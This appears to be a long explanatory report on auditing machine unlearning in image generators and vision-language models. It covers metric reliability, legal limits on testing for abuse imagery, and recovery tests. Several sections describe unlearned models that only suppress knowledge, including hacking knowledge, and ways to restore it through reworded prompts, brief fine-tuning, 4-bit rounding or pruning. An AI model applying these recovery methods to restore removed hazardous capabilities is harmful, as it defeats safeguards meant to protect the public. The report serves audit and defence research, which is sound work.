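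The correction removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the auditor estimates each error rate from 500 hand-labelled pictures, the 95% margin is about 4.6 percentage points. The true rate could then be anywhere from zero to 7.5%, a range too wide to check a limit of 2%. Narrowing the margin to 2 points would take about 10,000 generated pictures and 2,100 labelled ones that don't show her.

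Having people look at the flagged pictures is cheaper. If they correctly identify the 23 real likenesses among the 120, the estimate is still 2.9%, but the margin falls to about 1.2 points. This removes the false positives but not the misses, so the auditor should also have people check a random sample of the unflagged pictures.

The auditor must also measure the error rates on pictures from the erased model, where detectors may do worse. Wei and colleagues compared detectors' lists of the objects in pictures with lists made by people. On a scale where 1 means identical lists, the overlap for their best detector was 0.97 on the original model's pictures and about 0.68 on pictures from three erased models. Part of the drop may be due to the prompts, since the erased models also received the harder, descriptive ones. But erased models can produce distorted or partial versions of a target, and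 a detector trained on clear pictures could easily miss them. If the miss rate in the woman's case were 60%, the 23 confirmed likenesses would imply a true rate of 5.7%, twice the earlier estimate.

Published scores are open to the same doubt. Moon and colleagues' detector for artists' styles correctly classified 82.5% of the pictures in a separate test set. It found the erased style in 3.8% of RECELER's pictures. If it was wrong just as often on those pictures, and every mistake was a miss, the true share would be about 21%. A single accuracy figure can't rule out this worst case, so an auditor needs the false-positive rate and the miss rate separately.

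### Speech, music and video

Most published tests of erasure in generators use still images. SAFREE, one of the methods in *eval-unlearn*, is also meant for video, but the library tests it only on still images.

Some AI music developers assure musicians that they can remove a song from a trained model. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) reports a challenge to this from Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy. Castle rightly warns that a contract to leave songs out of future training doesn't prove that they have been removed from an existing model. He has launched a Machine Unlearning Research Hub, which gathers research and policy analysis, partly to help musicians negotiate licences, but it is not an independent audit. Houghton identifies no company that has published evidence of removing a song, and no outside test of such a claim.

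The test would depend on what the musician wants removed. For a particular song, the auditor could prompt the model with its title, lyrics or opening bars and check the output for copied passages with a music-matching program. Many songs share chords and rhythms, so the auditor should run the same test on songs that were not in the model's training data. For a singer's voice, the auditor could compare the output with real recordings using a speaker-recognition program, and would measure the program's false positives on singers who sound similar. Neither test could establish record removal, because a model can learn from a song without ever reproducing it.

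Testing video frame by frame also increases the risk of false positives. If a detector has a 1% false-positive rate on a single frame and the auditor counts a clip as a failure when any frame is flagged, a 100-frame clip would fail 63% of the time by chance, assuming the errors are independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the auditor can't calculate it from the single-frame rate and has to measure error rates on whole clips. The soundtrack needs its own test because a video could hide the woman's face and still reproduce her voice.

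### When the test picture would be illegal

For some content, producing the test images may itself be a crime. In the UK it is illegal to create or possess child sexual abuse images, even AI-generated ones, according to the government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026). In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the government acknowledged that the law blocked companies from testing whether their models could produce such images, or put them at serious legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't check whether their safeguards worked.

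The problem also affects images of adults. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without their consent, or even to request one, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks*. An auditor who asks a chatbot for such a picture could break the law, even if they expect it to refuse.

Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a route to lawful testing. It lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence. Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, and the Secretary of State must then authorise each tester. The regulations can impose conditions and fees, and make it an offence to break the conditions. When the government announced the plan in November 2025, it said that technology companies and child safety charities could become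 testers (BBC, *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*). It also planned a group of experts to prevent leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing (PublicTechnology, *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material*, 2025).

Section 111 does not itself authorise anyone. A search found no regulations made under it, but the search was not exhaustive, so an auditor should check the current position before planning a test.

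The Act creates an offence, not yet in force in August 2026, of making or adapting a tool for producing child sexual abuse images. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders, not AI developers. But an auditor who trains a model further after unlearning, to see whether it regains the ability to produce such images, might count as adapting such a tool. The planned defence can cover this offence, so an auditor should have authorisation before running this test.

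The defence may also have a gap because, in August 2026, the list of offences it could cover did not include possessing pornography that appears to show real relatives, or a real person who is under 16 or pretending to be. Those offences took effect on 6 November, according to PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026). They have their own defence of a legitimate reason, and the Secretary of State can extend the list.

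Without authorisation, an auditor can gather only indirect evidence about whether a model can generate child abuse images. Adult volunteers could consent to be the subjects when testing for intimate images, but children cannot give such consent. Checking the training data for abuse images is useful but not enough, because generators can combine things they learned separately. Mansi and colleagues give this as a reason retraining on cleaned data often fails.

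A stronger option is to test the broader claim that the model can't produce nudity at all, using prompts that concern only adults. A model that passed would be much less likely to produce sexual images of children. Few current methods seem likely to pass, since the best of the seven in the *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* still left unsafe content in 27% of pictures. The auditor would need legal advice and strict controls, because an unfiltered model might produce an illegal picture by accident.

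An auditor with access to a model's internals could test it without generating finished pictures. *Concept Acupuncturist* includes two scores that measure how unlearning has changed a model's internal representations. An auditor could use similar measurements to check whether the model still processes a forbidden concept differently from an unrelated one. However, the scores are meant as a diagnostic to use alongside tests on pictures. Before auditors could replace those tests, researchers would have to show, on lawful concepts, that the measurements reliably predict what the model can draw.

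## When does a forgetting score mean anything?

A vision-language model that correctly answers 5% of the questions about the photographed woman may have forgotten her. But it may never have learned about her, the scoring program may have misread its answers, or a bug may have stopped part of the test from running properly.

In *Metric Unreliability in Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026) describe an audit that checks for these problems before interpreting any score. They applied six unlearning methods at three learning rates to three base models from the LLaVA family: LLaVA itself, BakLLaVA and one built on Qwen. This produced 234 unlearned models. The multiple-choice questions came from MMBench, a test of general visual ability, and ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. Each forget set had 100 questions.

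### Three checks before the first score

A forgetting score is meaningful only if the model first learned the forget set. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each base model on all the questions and another, the retrained reference, on all the questions except the forget set. They proceeded to unlearning only if the first copy's accuracy on the forget set was at least 0.15 higher than the reference's.

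| Base model | Gap on MMBench | Gap on ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| BakLLaVA | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Qwen | 0.18 | 0.14 |

Qwen just missed the limit on ScienceQA, so the main results leave that combination out. MLLMU-Bench, the widely used benchmark of fictional people, also failed the check. The limit is fairly rough because there are only 100 questions. A gap of 15 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points, so the difference between 0.14 and 0.18 may be noise.

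Duplicates can close the gap by accident. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions, so each question appears nearly four times on average. If a random tenth of the rows goes into the forget set, and a question there has four copies in total, the chance that the other three are also in the forget set is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. Almost every such question would also be in the retain set. The reference would learn it, and any unlearning method that trains on the retain set would train the model on it again. Khan and colleagues advise removing this overlap before unlearning. That will be harder with a real person's photographs, because the copies may be cropped, resized or recompressed.

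Next, the scorer must tell right answers from wrong ones. Khan and colleagues recommend testing it on answers known to be correct, answers known to be wrong, and placebo answers that should earn nothing. They found that a lenient scorer can hide memorisation. If the scorer accepts a share f of wrong answers, a model with true accuracy a gets a measured accuracy of

a + (1 − a)f,

which shrinks the gap between two models by a factor of 1 − f. LLaVA's true scores on MMBench were 0.99 for the original model and 0.81 for the reference. A scorer that accepted half of all wrong answers would report 0.995 and 0.905, and the gap would fall from 0.18 to 0.09. It is easy to write such a scorer by mistake. One that accepts any reply containing the letter of the right option would mark "I can't say" as correct whenever the answer was A.

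Finally, the code must work as described. Khan and colleagues deliberately put two bugs into their program, each of which stopped the model from memorising the forget set without producing an error message. An auditor who saw only the final scores could have mistaken either result for successful forgetting. Auditors can detect such bugs by checking the size of the gap before unlearning.

An earlier version of the same paper, with 36 unlearned models, shows what can happen without these checks. On MLLMU-Bench, all four methods had a seemingly perfect forget accuracy of 0, but a retain accuracy of only 2%. On UnLOK-VQA, every method scored 100% on both the forget and retain sets. The paper attributed this to failed unlearning, although an overly lenient scorer could produce the same result. Only the third benchmark distinguished between the methods, yet the paper's leaderboard averaged all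 three.

### Benchmarks whose facts the model barely learned

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember*, had already found the memorisation problem in benchmarks that use invented people. They fine-tuned LLaVA on FIUBench and MLLMU-Bench and asked it to complete the sentence "The name of the person in the image is". The least likely parts of the correct name had an average probability of 0.05% on FIUBench and 0.41% on MLLMU-Bench. Because the model would almost never have given the correct name, there was little for an unlearning method to make it forget.

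They trace the failure to two features of the training data. One is too little repetition. FIUBench, for example, has one picture and 20 questions per person. When Kwon and colleagues trained models on 20 to 200 questions about a single person, recall improved substantially with the number of questions, though signs of overfitting appeared at 180. The other is that benchmark questions with a picture almost never name the person, so the model has to learn who the person is and what is true of them in one step. Recall was best when 70% of the training questions included the name.

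Their own benchmark, ReMem, has only 20 invented people but gives each one 100 pictures and 100 questions, in that 70:30 mix. After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave the exact fact in 91.5% of answers, up from 13.3%. On new pictures and differently worded questions, it scored 81.3%. Other researchers have begun to use ReMem. *AIM* (2026) tests its proposed unlearning method on both ReMem and MLLMU-Bench.

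MLLMU-Bench results should therefore be rechecked, including Chen and colleagues' comparison of ten methods, in which GD and MIP-Editor tied for first place. They combined several measurements into a forgetting score, where a higher score is supposed to mean better forgetting. The model that had learned the forget set scored 0.687 before any unlearning, and the reference model that had never seen it scored 0.696, so perfect unlearning should raise the score by about 0.009. GD, which had the highest forgetting score, raised it by 0.094, about ten times as much. Removing what the model had learned from the forget set can't by itself explain a change that large. Chen and colleagues also picked each method's best version using the same questions on which they reported its results, which tends to inflate every method's results.

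### Why the lowest forget accuracy is not the best

Khan and colleagues' reference models, retrained without the forget questions, still answered 77–85% of them correctly, because a model can work out many of the answers from the picture or from related questions in the retain set. A much lower score after unlearning is therefore a sign that the unlearning damaged the model.

To measure how far a model is from the right result, they add up its distances from the reference on both sets:

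D = |FA − FA*| + |RA − RA*|,

where FA is forget accuracy, RA is retain accuracy and the starred values belong to the reference. The next table works this out for LLaVA on MMBench. The third row is invented, to show a model that forgets "perfectly" in the naive sense and loses nothing else.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Retain accuracy | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0 |
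| Original model, no unlearning | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19 |
| Invented: no forget question right | 0 | 0.96 | 0.81 + 0 = 0.81 |

The invented model is more than four times as far from the reference as a model that has unlearned nothing. Real results could be even worse. Random Labels, which trains the model on wrong answers to the forget questions, had the lowest forget accuracy of all at the highest learning rate, but its D was 1.49. At that distance, its forget and retain accuracies must have added up to just 0.28, which is worse than guessing on a four-option test.

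Khan and colleagues count a model as healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70, and 170 of the 234 models met this cut-off. Across all 234, lower forget accuracy tended to go with a larger D, because the models with the lowest scores had collapsed. Among the healthy models, lower forget accuracy usually went with a smaller D. This reversal held at cut-offs between 0.60 and 0.80, but it was statistically clear in only two of the five combinations of base model and test. A provider can therefore reasonably offer falling forget accuracy as evidence of progress if the model is otherwise intact and the score is still above the reference's.

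Text models show the same pattern. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. Its forgetting score ran from 0 for the original model towards 1 for a model with no trace of the knowledge. The retrained reference scored 0.31, while GD scored 0.97. On a separate privacy score, which compares each model's response to membership inference with the reference's, the reference scored 1 and GD scored 0.003, because GD behaved so differently from the reference on the forget set. SimNPO, a simplified version of NPO, had a forgetting score of 0.32 and ranked first overall.

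The same mistake can creep into the design of a measurement. ReMem includes an "exposure" score, which ranks the true fact among all the values in the dataset, such as all the jobs, by how readily the model would produce it:

Exposure = 100 × (number of values − rank) / (number of values − 1).

A score of 100 means that the true fact comes first and 0 that it comes last. Kwon and colleagues treat lower scores as better. They warn that NPO's score of about 52 may mean that it only masked the knowledge. But a model that knew nothing would put the true fact in the middle of the list on average, which gives a score of 50. By this measure NPO did almost exactly what it should, and a score of 0 would be suspicious, since the model would need some trace of the fact to keep ranking it last. (An average of 50 could also hide some facts near the top and others near the bottom, so an auditor should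 look at the individual ranks.)

NPO's other ReMem results are less reassuring. When questions included the person's name, the model still gave the exact fact in 22% of answers to the training questions and 32% of answers to new ones. The base model scored about 13% before it learned anything about these people. After NPO, the model also gave the exact fact in only 50% of answers about the people it was meant to retain.

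### Matching the scores without matching the model

Every unlearning method starts from the original model, which is already fairly close to the reference, so a useful test is whether unlearning brought the model any closer. On D, 132 of the 170 healthy models ended up closer to the reference's scores than the original model was.

Khan and colleagues then compared the models' internal activations on the forget questions. Of the 170 models, 159 were farther from the reference than the original model was, and the other 11 were at most 2.2% closer. The median model was 13% to 31% farther away, depending on the base model and test.

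Moving the models in an unrelated direction would be enough to produce this result, so it doesn't show that unlearning pushed them in the wrong direction. If the original model is a distance d from the reference, and unlearning moves it by s at right angles to the line between them, the new distance is √(d² + s²). A step about half as long as d adds 13%, and one about 85% as long adds 31%. The audit also used only one reference for each setting, so it can't show how far apart two references trained with different random choices would be. Khan and colleagues rightly conclude only that the methods match the reference's scores without moving towards it internally.

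Comparisons of the models' outputs support the same conclusion, but less strongly. On the forget set, the answer probabilities of only 65 of the 170 models moved closer to the reference's. On test questions that none of the models had trained on or unlearned, models with lower forget accuracy agreed with the reference less often, and this also held among healthy models.

The difference matters very little for a claim of output suppression, provided the answers themselves are acceptable, but it matters a good deal for a claim of record removal. The formal definitions of removal depend on whether anyone could tell the unlearned model from a retrained one, and someone with access to the activations apparently could.

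Membership inference did not help identify the models whose scores were closest to the reference's. Among healthy models, the attack's success had a correlation of −0.23 with D (95% interval −0.44 to +0.01), so if anything it did slightly better against the closer models. Khan and colleagues used a single attack based on the model's confidence, and attacks calibrated for each record might do better. But a provider who reports only that a simple membership attack failed has given little evidence that the model resembles a retrained one.

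### What happened when the answer options moved

A model can memorise the answer to a multiple-choice question, such as "C" for a particular picture and wording, without learning the fact behind it. To check for this, Khan and colleagues rotated the answer options, which changed their letters but kept their contents. For LLaVA and BakLLaVA, the gap between the original model and the reference shrank from 0.18–0.21 to 0.05–0.11. Most of what these models had memorised was tied to the exact question. This fits the finding in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* that results on training examples can differ greatly from results on new ones.

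They then trained LLaVA again, showing it each question with its options in four different orders. This time the gap stayed at 0.14 even with the options in reverse, an order the model had never seen, so the model had learned the content. After unlearning, they took the ScienceQA forget questions that the models got wrong in the original order and asked them again in the other orders. The unlearned models answered 25% of them correctly in all the other orders, compared with 6% for the retrained reference. On MMBench the figures hardly differed, at 9% and 7%.

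The ScienceQA result suggests that unlearning suppressed the answer in one format and left it available in others, but the evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look. A reference that gets 77–85% of 100 questions right gets only 15 to 23 wrong, so its 6% is probably one question out of about 17, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 29%. Khan and colleagues also ran this experiment on only one base model with one random seed.

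The unlearned model's general ability to read the picture may also explain some of the 25%, since the reference can answer most forget questions without having trained on them. A cleaner test would count only the questions that the reference gets wrong in every order. Under either explanation, the forget accuracy in the original order made the change look more thorough than it was.

The comparison with a reference is still a clear improvement on the paper's earlier version. That version reported a small pilot in which indirect questions recovered the fact in 23 of 24 cases where an unlearned model no longer gave it when asked directly. Some of these questions asked whether a wrong answer was right, and a "no" was counted as recovered knowledge. But a model that knows nothing about the person can also say no, and the pilot gave no figure for such a model.

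Reordering the answer options is a mild test. It keeps the same picture and wording and does not test open-ended answers, so it can't replace tests with new photographs and reworded questions.

### Testing the measurements themselves

The same unlearning methods can rank differently depending on the measurement. In the earlier version of Khan and colleagues' paper, gradient ascent ranked first of four methods on membership inference and last on activation distance. Someone therefore has to find out which measurements are reliable.

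Dorna and colleagues developed a way to do this for text models. They trained 30 models on data that included the forget set and 30 on similar data without it, then checked whether each measurement separated the two groups. They define faithfulness as the probability that a measurement gives a higher score to a randomly chosen model with the knowledge than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. To test robustness, they took unlearned models that had passed and either stored their weights at lower precision or briefly trained them on the forget set again. If the measurement is robust, the models should still pass after the first change. After the second, an unlearned model's score should not rise faster than that of a model that never had the knowledge.

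Chen and colleagues adapted the method to LLaVA-1.5-7B and MLLMU-Bench. Seven measurements appear in both studies, including these five:

- **ROUGE** counts the words that the model's answer shares with the correct one.
- **Probability** is how likely the model is to produce the correct answer.
- **Truth ratio** compares the probabilities of true and false answers.
- **LOSS** and **Min-K%++** are membership inference attacks based on the probabilities the model gives to the text.

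| Measurement | Faithfulness, text | Faithfulness, images | Robustness, text | Robustness, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Probability | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| LOSS | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

Truth ratio was the most faithful measurement in the text study. In the image study it was the most robust, but its faithfulness was only middling. The studies used different models and facts, so the images may not explain the difference. Even so, an auditor can't assume that a measurement that worked well on text will work well on a vision-language model. Min-K%++ did so poorly with images that passing it is very little evidence of forgetting.

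Plain accuracy gives the weakest results for an acceptance criterion. Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice score had a faithfulness of 0.60 and their fill-in-the-blank score 0.63. Both are versions of forget accuracy, the figure that providers are most likely to report, and they barely distinguished models that had seen the forget set from models that had not, perhaps partly because MLLMU-Bench's facts are hard to learn. The models that had seen the set must have learned something from it, though, because the KS test separated the two groups almost perfectly, at 0.99. That test compares the whole spread of a model's truth ratios with that of a retrained reference model, so an auditor without one can't use it. BLEU, which counts matching phrases and needs no reference model, reached 0.91 and had the best overall score.

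Measurements that use a model's internals may do better. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measurements on text models and ranked its own activation-based measurement first for both faithfulness and robustness. That result comes from the measurement's own designers and a model with 1 billion weights, so it needs repeating elsewhere. Auditors would also need more than black-box access to use the measurement.

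All of these studies, including Khan and colleagues' audit, used facts that researchers had added by fine-tuning. An auditor with the training data for a provider's fine-tuned assistant could train matched models with and without the forget set, and measure how often a proposed test is wrong before relying on it. Matched models would cost far too much to train for knowledge from pre-training, and the error rates of these measurements on such knowledge are unknown.

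## How can a test tell erased knowledge from suppressed knowledge?

Suppose a model is trained to unlearn that a woman in a photograph is an architect. The training may erase the fact, or it may suppress it by teaching the model not to state what it still holds. Ordinary questions can't distinguish the two, because the model answers "I don't know" in both cases.

An auditor can run a recovery test, changing the question, the picture or the model to try to bring the unlearned fact back. The LessWrong post *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* explains that suppressed abilities can return quickly because the structure that supports them is still in the weights. A little training only has to reconnect that structure to the output, which is much faster than building it again.

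### How a model can hide an answer

In November 2026 Anthropic published a study of 23 text models that had unlearned knowledge of hacking. In multiple-choice tests some scored close to 25%, about what guessing would give. The researchers then compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. According to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), 14 of the 23 models still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

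The models suppressed answers in two main ways. In some, any text about hacking set off a disturbance that scrambled the internal computation. In others, the answer seemed to form about halfway through the layers, and the last layers suppressed it. *Erase or Hide?*, an ICLR 2026 paper, similarly reports that common unlearning methods create neurons that suppress knowledge instead of removing it.

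In a few of the models, the Anthropic researchers reset several dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning, and the models again ranked some right answers first. The reset itself may have restored some knowledge, because it copied a little of the original model back in. Another experiment avoided that problem by using a change that unlearning had caused, a shift in the models' activations in one general direction whenever they read a hacking question. For two unlearning methods, the researchers removed only that shift, and the share of right answers ranked first rose from 32–47% to 72–84%. One shift shared by all the questions could hardly contain their separate answers, so the models must have kept much of the knowledge. The study covers particular models and methods, and as Inc. Russia points out, it does not prove that complete removal is impossible.

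### The Microsoft and UMass Amherst study

Microsoft Research presented a recovery study in *Forgotten, or just hidden?* on 30 November 2026. The full paper, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), is from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft. The study tested only text.

They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on TOFU (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a set of 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. They then used six methods to make the model forget two, ten or twenty of the authors. Four of the methods, NPO, SimNPO, RMU and AltPO, change the model's weights. AltPO does this by penalising the true answer and rewarding a plausible alternative. The other two leave the weights unchanged. SPUL adds a learned prompt, and ICUL puts examples with a wrong answer before the question.

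Gupta and colleagues first measured forget quality, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the model's behaviour on the forget set resembles that of a retrained reference model. They then tested the four methods that change the model by trying to recover the facts about the two forgotten authors. A second language model wrote and revised prompts in eight styles, and a third scored how much of the right answer each response revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

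| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | Forget quality, 20 authors | Recovery rate, 2 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.006 | not tested |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.001 | not tested |
| No unlearning | – | – | 87.5% |

SimNPO scored almost perfectly on forget quality, yet its recovery rate was only about 13 points below that of the model that had unlearned nothing. This is partly because forget quality is a p-value. A score near 1 means a statistical test found no difference from the reference, but with 40 questions the test can miss a large difference.

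The recovery rates probably overstate how much knowledge was left. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, the automatic judge was right about seven. In two of the other three, it counted a wrong answer as a recovery. One of those wrong answers gave an author's father's occupation as architect instead of florist, and still scored 0.739. Other answers were easy to guess. In the paper's main example, the model correctly gave Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. The response that credited him with the Prix Goncourt is harder to explain as a guess, since nothing in his name suggests a French literary prize.

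The elaborate prompts also made little difference. Prompts that only asked for the full answer had recovery rates of 77.5% to 82.5%, higher than the average for three of the four methods. The scoring may therefore explain as much of the gap between the two measurements as the pressure of the prompts does. Gupta and colleagues did not test a retrained reference model with the same prompts, so nobody knows how many "recoveries" a model never trained on information about these authors would have produced.

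They also asked the questions in seven other languages, and only 2.95% of the responses counted as leaks, with none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese. These figures may understate the leakage, because the test scored responses by the words they shared with the reference answer. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference was in English, the test would have missed many correct answers.

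### What access each test needs

| Recovery test | What the auditor changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed questions | The wording, context, format or language | Queries only |
| Altered images | The photograph, its crop, or where the question appears | Queries only |
| Internal tests | Nothing, or the activations while the model runs | Answer probabilities, or control of the activations |
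| Brief further training | The weights, using a small amount of data | The weights, or a fine-tuning service |
| Reduced precision | How exactly the computer stores each weight | The weights, or a compressed version from the provider |

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several tests in *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, using text models that had to forget 30 real public figures. They scored each answer by how much of the correct wording it contained. The original Llama-3-8B model scored 0.794. A version trained to refuse scored 0.456 on plain questions but 0.805 when a general instruction came before the question, so a test that only queried the model was enough to expose the suppression.

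The version unlearned with gradient ascent scored 0.274 on plain questions. Tests that changed only the wording or context lowered the score to between 0.014 and 0.157, but disturbing the model's activations raised it to 0.538. An auditor limited to queries would have found no sign of this remaining knowledge.

Reduced precision works because unlearning often changes each weight only slightly. At 4 bits, a weight can take 16 values, so rounding may undo the change. *reversing unlearning with compression techniques*, another LessWrong post, reports that after 4-bit rounding, text models unlearned with GD and RMU regained roughly two-thirds of the original model's level. Pruning, which sets the smallest weights to zero, had a larger effect. With 20% of the weights pruned, the GD model's average probability for the right answer rose from 0.028 to 0.979, compared with 0.104 for a model that had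 never learned the facts.

This is strong evidence of suppression, because neither rounding nor pruning adds information about the facts to the model. It also means a provider could accidentally undo its own unlearning by compressing a model to make it cheaper to run.

### Recovery in vision-language models

Lin, Jia and colleagues (2026) report the broadest multimodal results in *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models*. They used thirteen methods to make Qwen2.5-VL-3B forget the faces of three public figures while still recognising seven others.

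Some methods seemed to work until the question changed. After RAZOR, which edits selected layers of the image encoder, the model failed to name the three people in 94% of their photographs. But when the question gave the correct name and asked whether this was the person, the model answered yes for 93% of the photographs. The questions used only correct names, so a model that always answers yes would appear to know just as much. A fair test would also include wrong names. HFRU, which retrains the image encoder, did much better. The model did not answer yes for 96% of the photographs of forgotten people, and it still answered yes for 99% of the photographs of people it was meant to remember.

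Lin and colleagues then trained the unlearned models on part of the forget set. The table shows how often four of these models named the forgotten people. The original model named them for 77% of photographs.

| Method | No further training | 1% of the forget set | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLUG | 4% | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| RAZOR | 6% | 78% | 90% | 95% |
| HFRU | 0.3% | 16% | 8% | 97% |
| MMUnlearner | 0% | 0.3% | 0% | 45% |

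Training on one per cent of the forget set, roughly a dozen photographs, was enough to undo SLUG, which changes a single layer. MMUnlearner, which changes only the weights most closely tied to the forget set, was undone only when the training used much more data. But the training examples paired the faces with the original model's answers, which usually included the right names, so some of the apparent recovery may be new learning. The study had no retrained reference with which to measure how much.

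Training on unrelated pictures avoids this problem, since the model can't learn anyone's name from them. In Lin and colleagues' full results, after training on 200 such pictures, the model unlearned with WGA, a weighted form of gradient ascent, named the forgotten people in 88% of photographs, up from 60%. With RMU the figure rose from 46% to 71%. With UNDIAL, which trains the model to give the right words lower probabilities, it rose from 0.3% to 27%, and recognition of the people the model should still know rose from 3% to 97%. For these methods, at least part of the forgetting was suppression that harmless training could reverse, although Lin and colleagues conclude that such training does not restore forgotten knowledge and mainly harms recognition of the people the model should still know.

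Other multimodal studies point both ways:

- Balaji and colleagues readily recovered unlearned hazardous knowledge when they attacked vision-language models, and describe the unlearning as shallow.
- *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) measured leaks in a model's written reasoning. On LLaVA-1.5-7B the leakage rate was 78.5% before unlearning and 61–72% after six methods. Multiple-choice accuracy on the forget set had fallen only from 52% to 41–47%, so this is as much a sign of weak forgetting as of hidden knowledge.
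- *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports that its own method held up well. Training on 20% of the forgotten visual data raised accuracy on the forget set only from 29.3% to 30.6%.
- *Rethinking Supervision Targets for Multimodal LLM Unlearning* (2026) tested Gemma4-E4B with hostile prompts and with questions written inside the pictures. Training the model to say "I don't know" gave the lowest average recovery rate, 8.8%, but left it with a general ability score of only 35 out of 100, so some of that resistance may simply be damage.

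### How a retrained reference makes the test fair

A recovery test can create the knowledge it is supposed to detect, because a hint may make the answer easy to guess and further training may teach it. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) therefore proposes that tests add as little information as possible to the model. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the data used for further training contain no direct information about the test questions.

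Deeb and Roger met this requirement by splitting the forgotten facts into two groups. They trained the unlearned model on the first group and tested it on the second, which nobody could work out from the first. In their 2024 experiments, accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its original level, according to 新智元. For the photographed woman, an auditor could train the model on her home town and school, then ask about her illness.

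Even this doesn't rule out lucky guesses or general improvement, so the auditor should give a retrained reference the same treatment. *From Dormant to Deleted* (NeurIPS 2025) made this comparison using image classifiers that had unlearned particular pictures. Their accuracy on those pictures was about 50% after unlearning, and further training on the retain set alone raised it to nearly 100%. The same training left the retrained reference at 50%, so the difference must have come from something the unlearned models had kept.

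The control can also show that suspicion of a method is unfounded. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) tested classifiers that had forgotten one class of CIFAR-10 images, such as cars. The test needs the classifier's weights but no real pictures. It generates random internal representations, selects those the classifier is least sure about, labels them as the forgotten class and retrains only the last layer. The table shows the average accuracy on real pictures of the forgotten class.

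| Model | Before the recovery test | After |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 33% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 33% |
| Further training on the retain set | 0% | 32% |
| DELETE | 0% | 95% |
| Bad Teacher | 1% | 96% |

The reference had never seen the class but still reached 33%, because features learned from other pictures help a model recognise new ones. Without that figure, an auditor might have failed SCRUB for a recovery no greater than the reference's. DELETE and Bad Teacher clearly left much more knowledge of the class in the model.

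An acceptance criterion can state the result as

extra recovery at budget *b* = score of the unlearned model after *b* − score of the reference after *b*.

The budget *b* covers everything the tester uses, including queries, training examples, computing time and the number of settings tried. Suppose a company has deleted data about many people, and the auditor allows £50 of training per model. After that training, the unlearned model answers 45% of 400 held-out questions correctly and the reference answers 30%. The extra recovery is 15 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6.6 points if the questions are independent. If the criterion allows 5 points, the model fails, because even the low end of that range is above 8. Training is random, so the auditor should repeat both runs several times.

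The budget has to be fixed in advance because the verdict can depend on it. In the study by Lin and colleagues, MMUnlearner would pass with a budget of 10% of the forget set and might well fail with 25%. The verdict can also depend on how the auditor combines results. Dehghani and colleagues compute a score for each class that rises with recovery and falls with damage to the other classes, and they report the largest excess over the reference. This suits a search for the worst case, but the largest of ten noisy differences will usually be positive. Further training on the retain set has a largest excess of 0.18, although its average recovery is slightly below the reference's.

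If retraining a reference model is too expensive, the auditor could use a similar person who never appeared in the data as a control. The auditor would train one copy of the unlearned model on half of the woman's facts and another copy on half of the other person's. If the first copy does much better on the woman's remaining facts than the second does on the other person's, the unlearned model probably kept some information about her. This test is weaker than comparison with a retrained model because one person's facts may be easier to guess than the other's.

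### Traces of a forgotten class

A test can also detect suppressed knowledge without trying to recover it. A classifier that has never seen a car tends to label cars as trucks, the most similar class it was trained on. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) bases a test on this tendency. Using only the model's "truck" score, the test measures how often a car's score would pass for a truck's. On CIFAR-10 this happened for 90% of cars in models retrained without cars, but for only 17% after gradient ascent and 10% after SCRUB. These two methods had pushed the scores for cars away from those a model never trained on cars would give. The paper's own method, which shifts probability towards similar classes, reached 84%.

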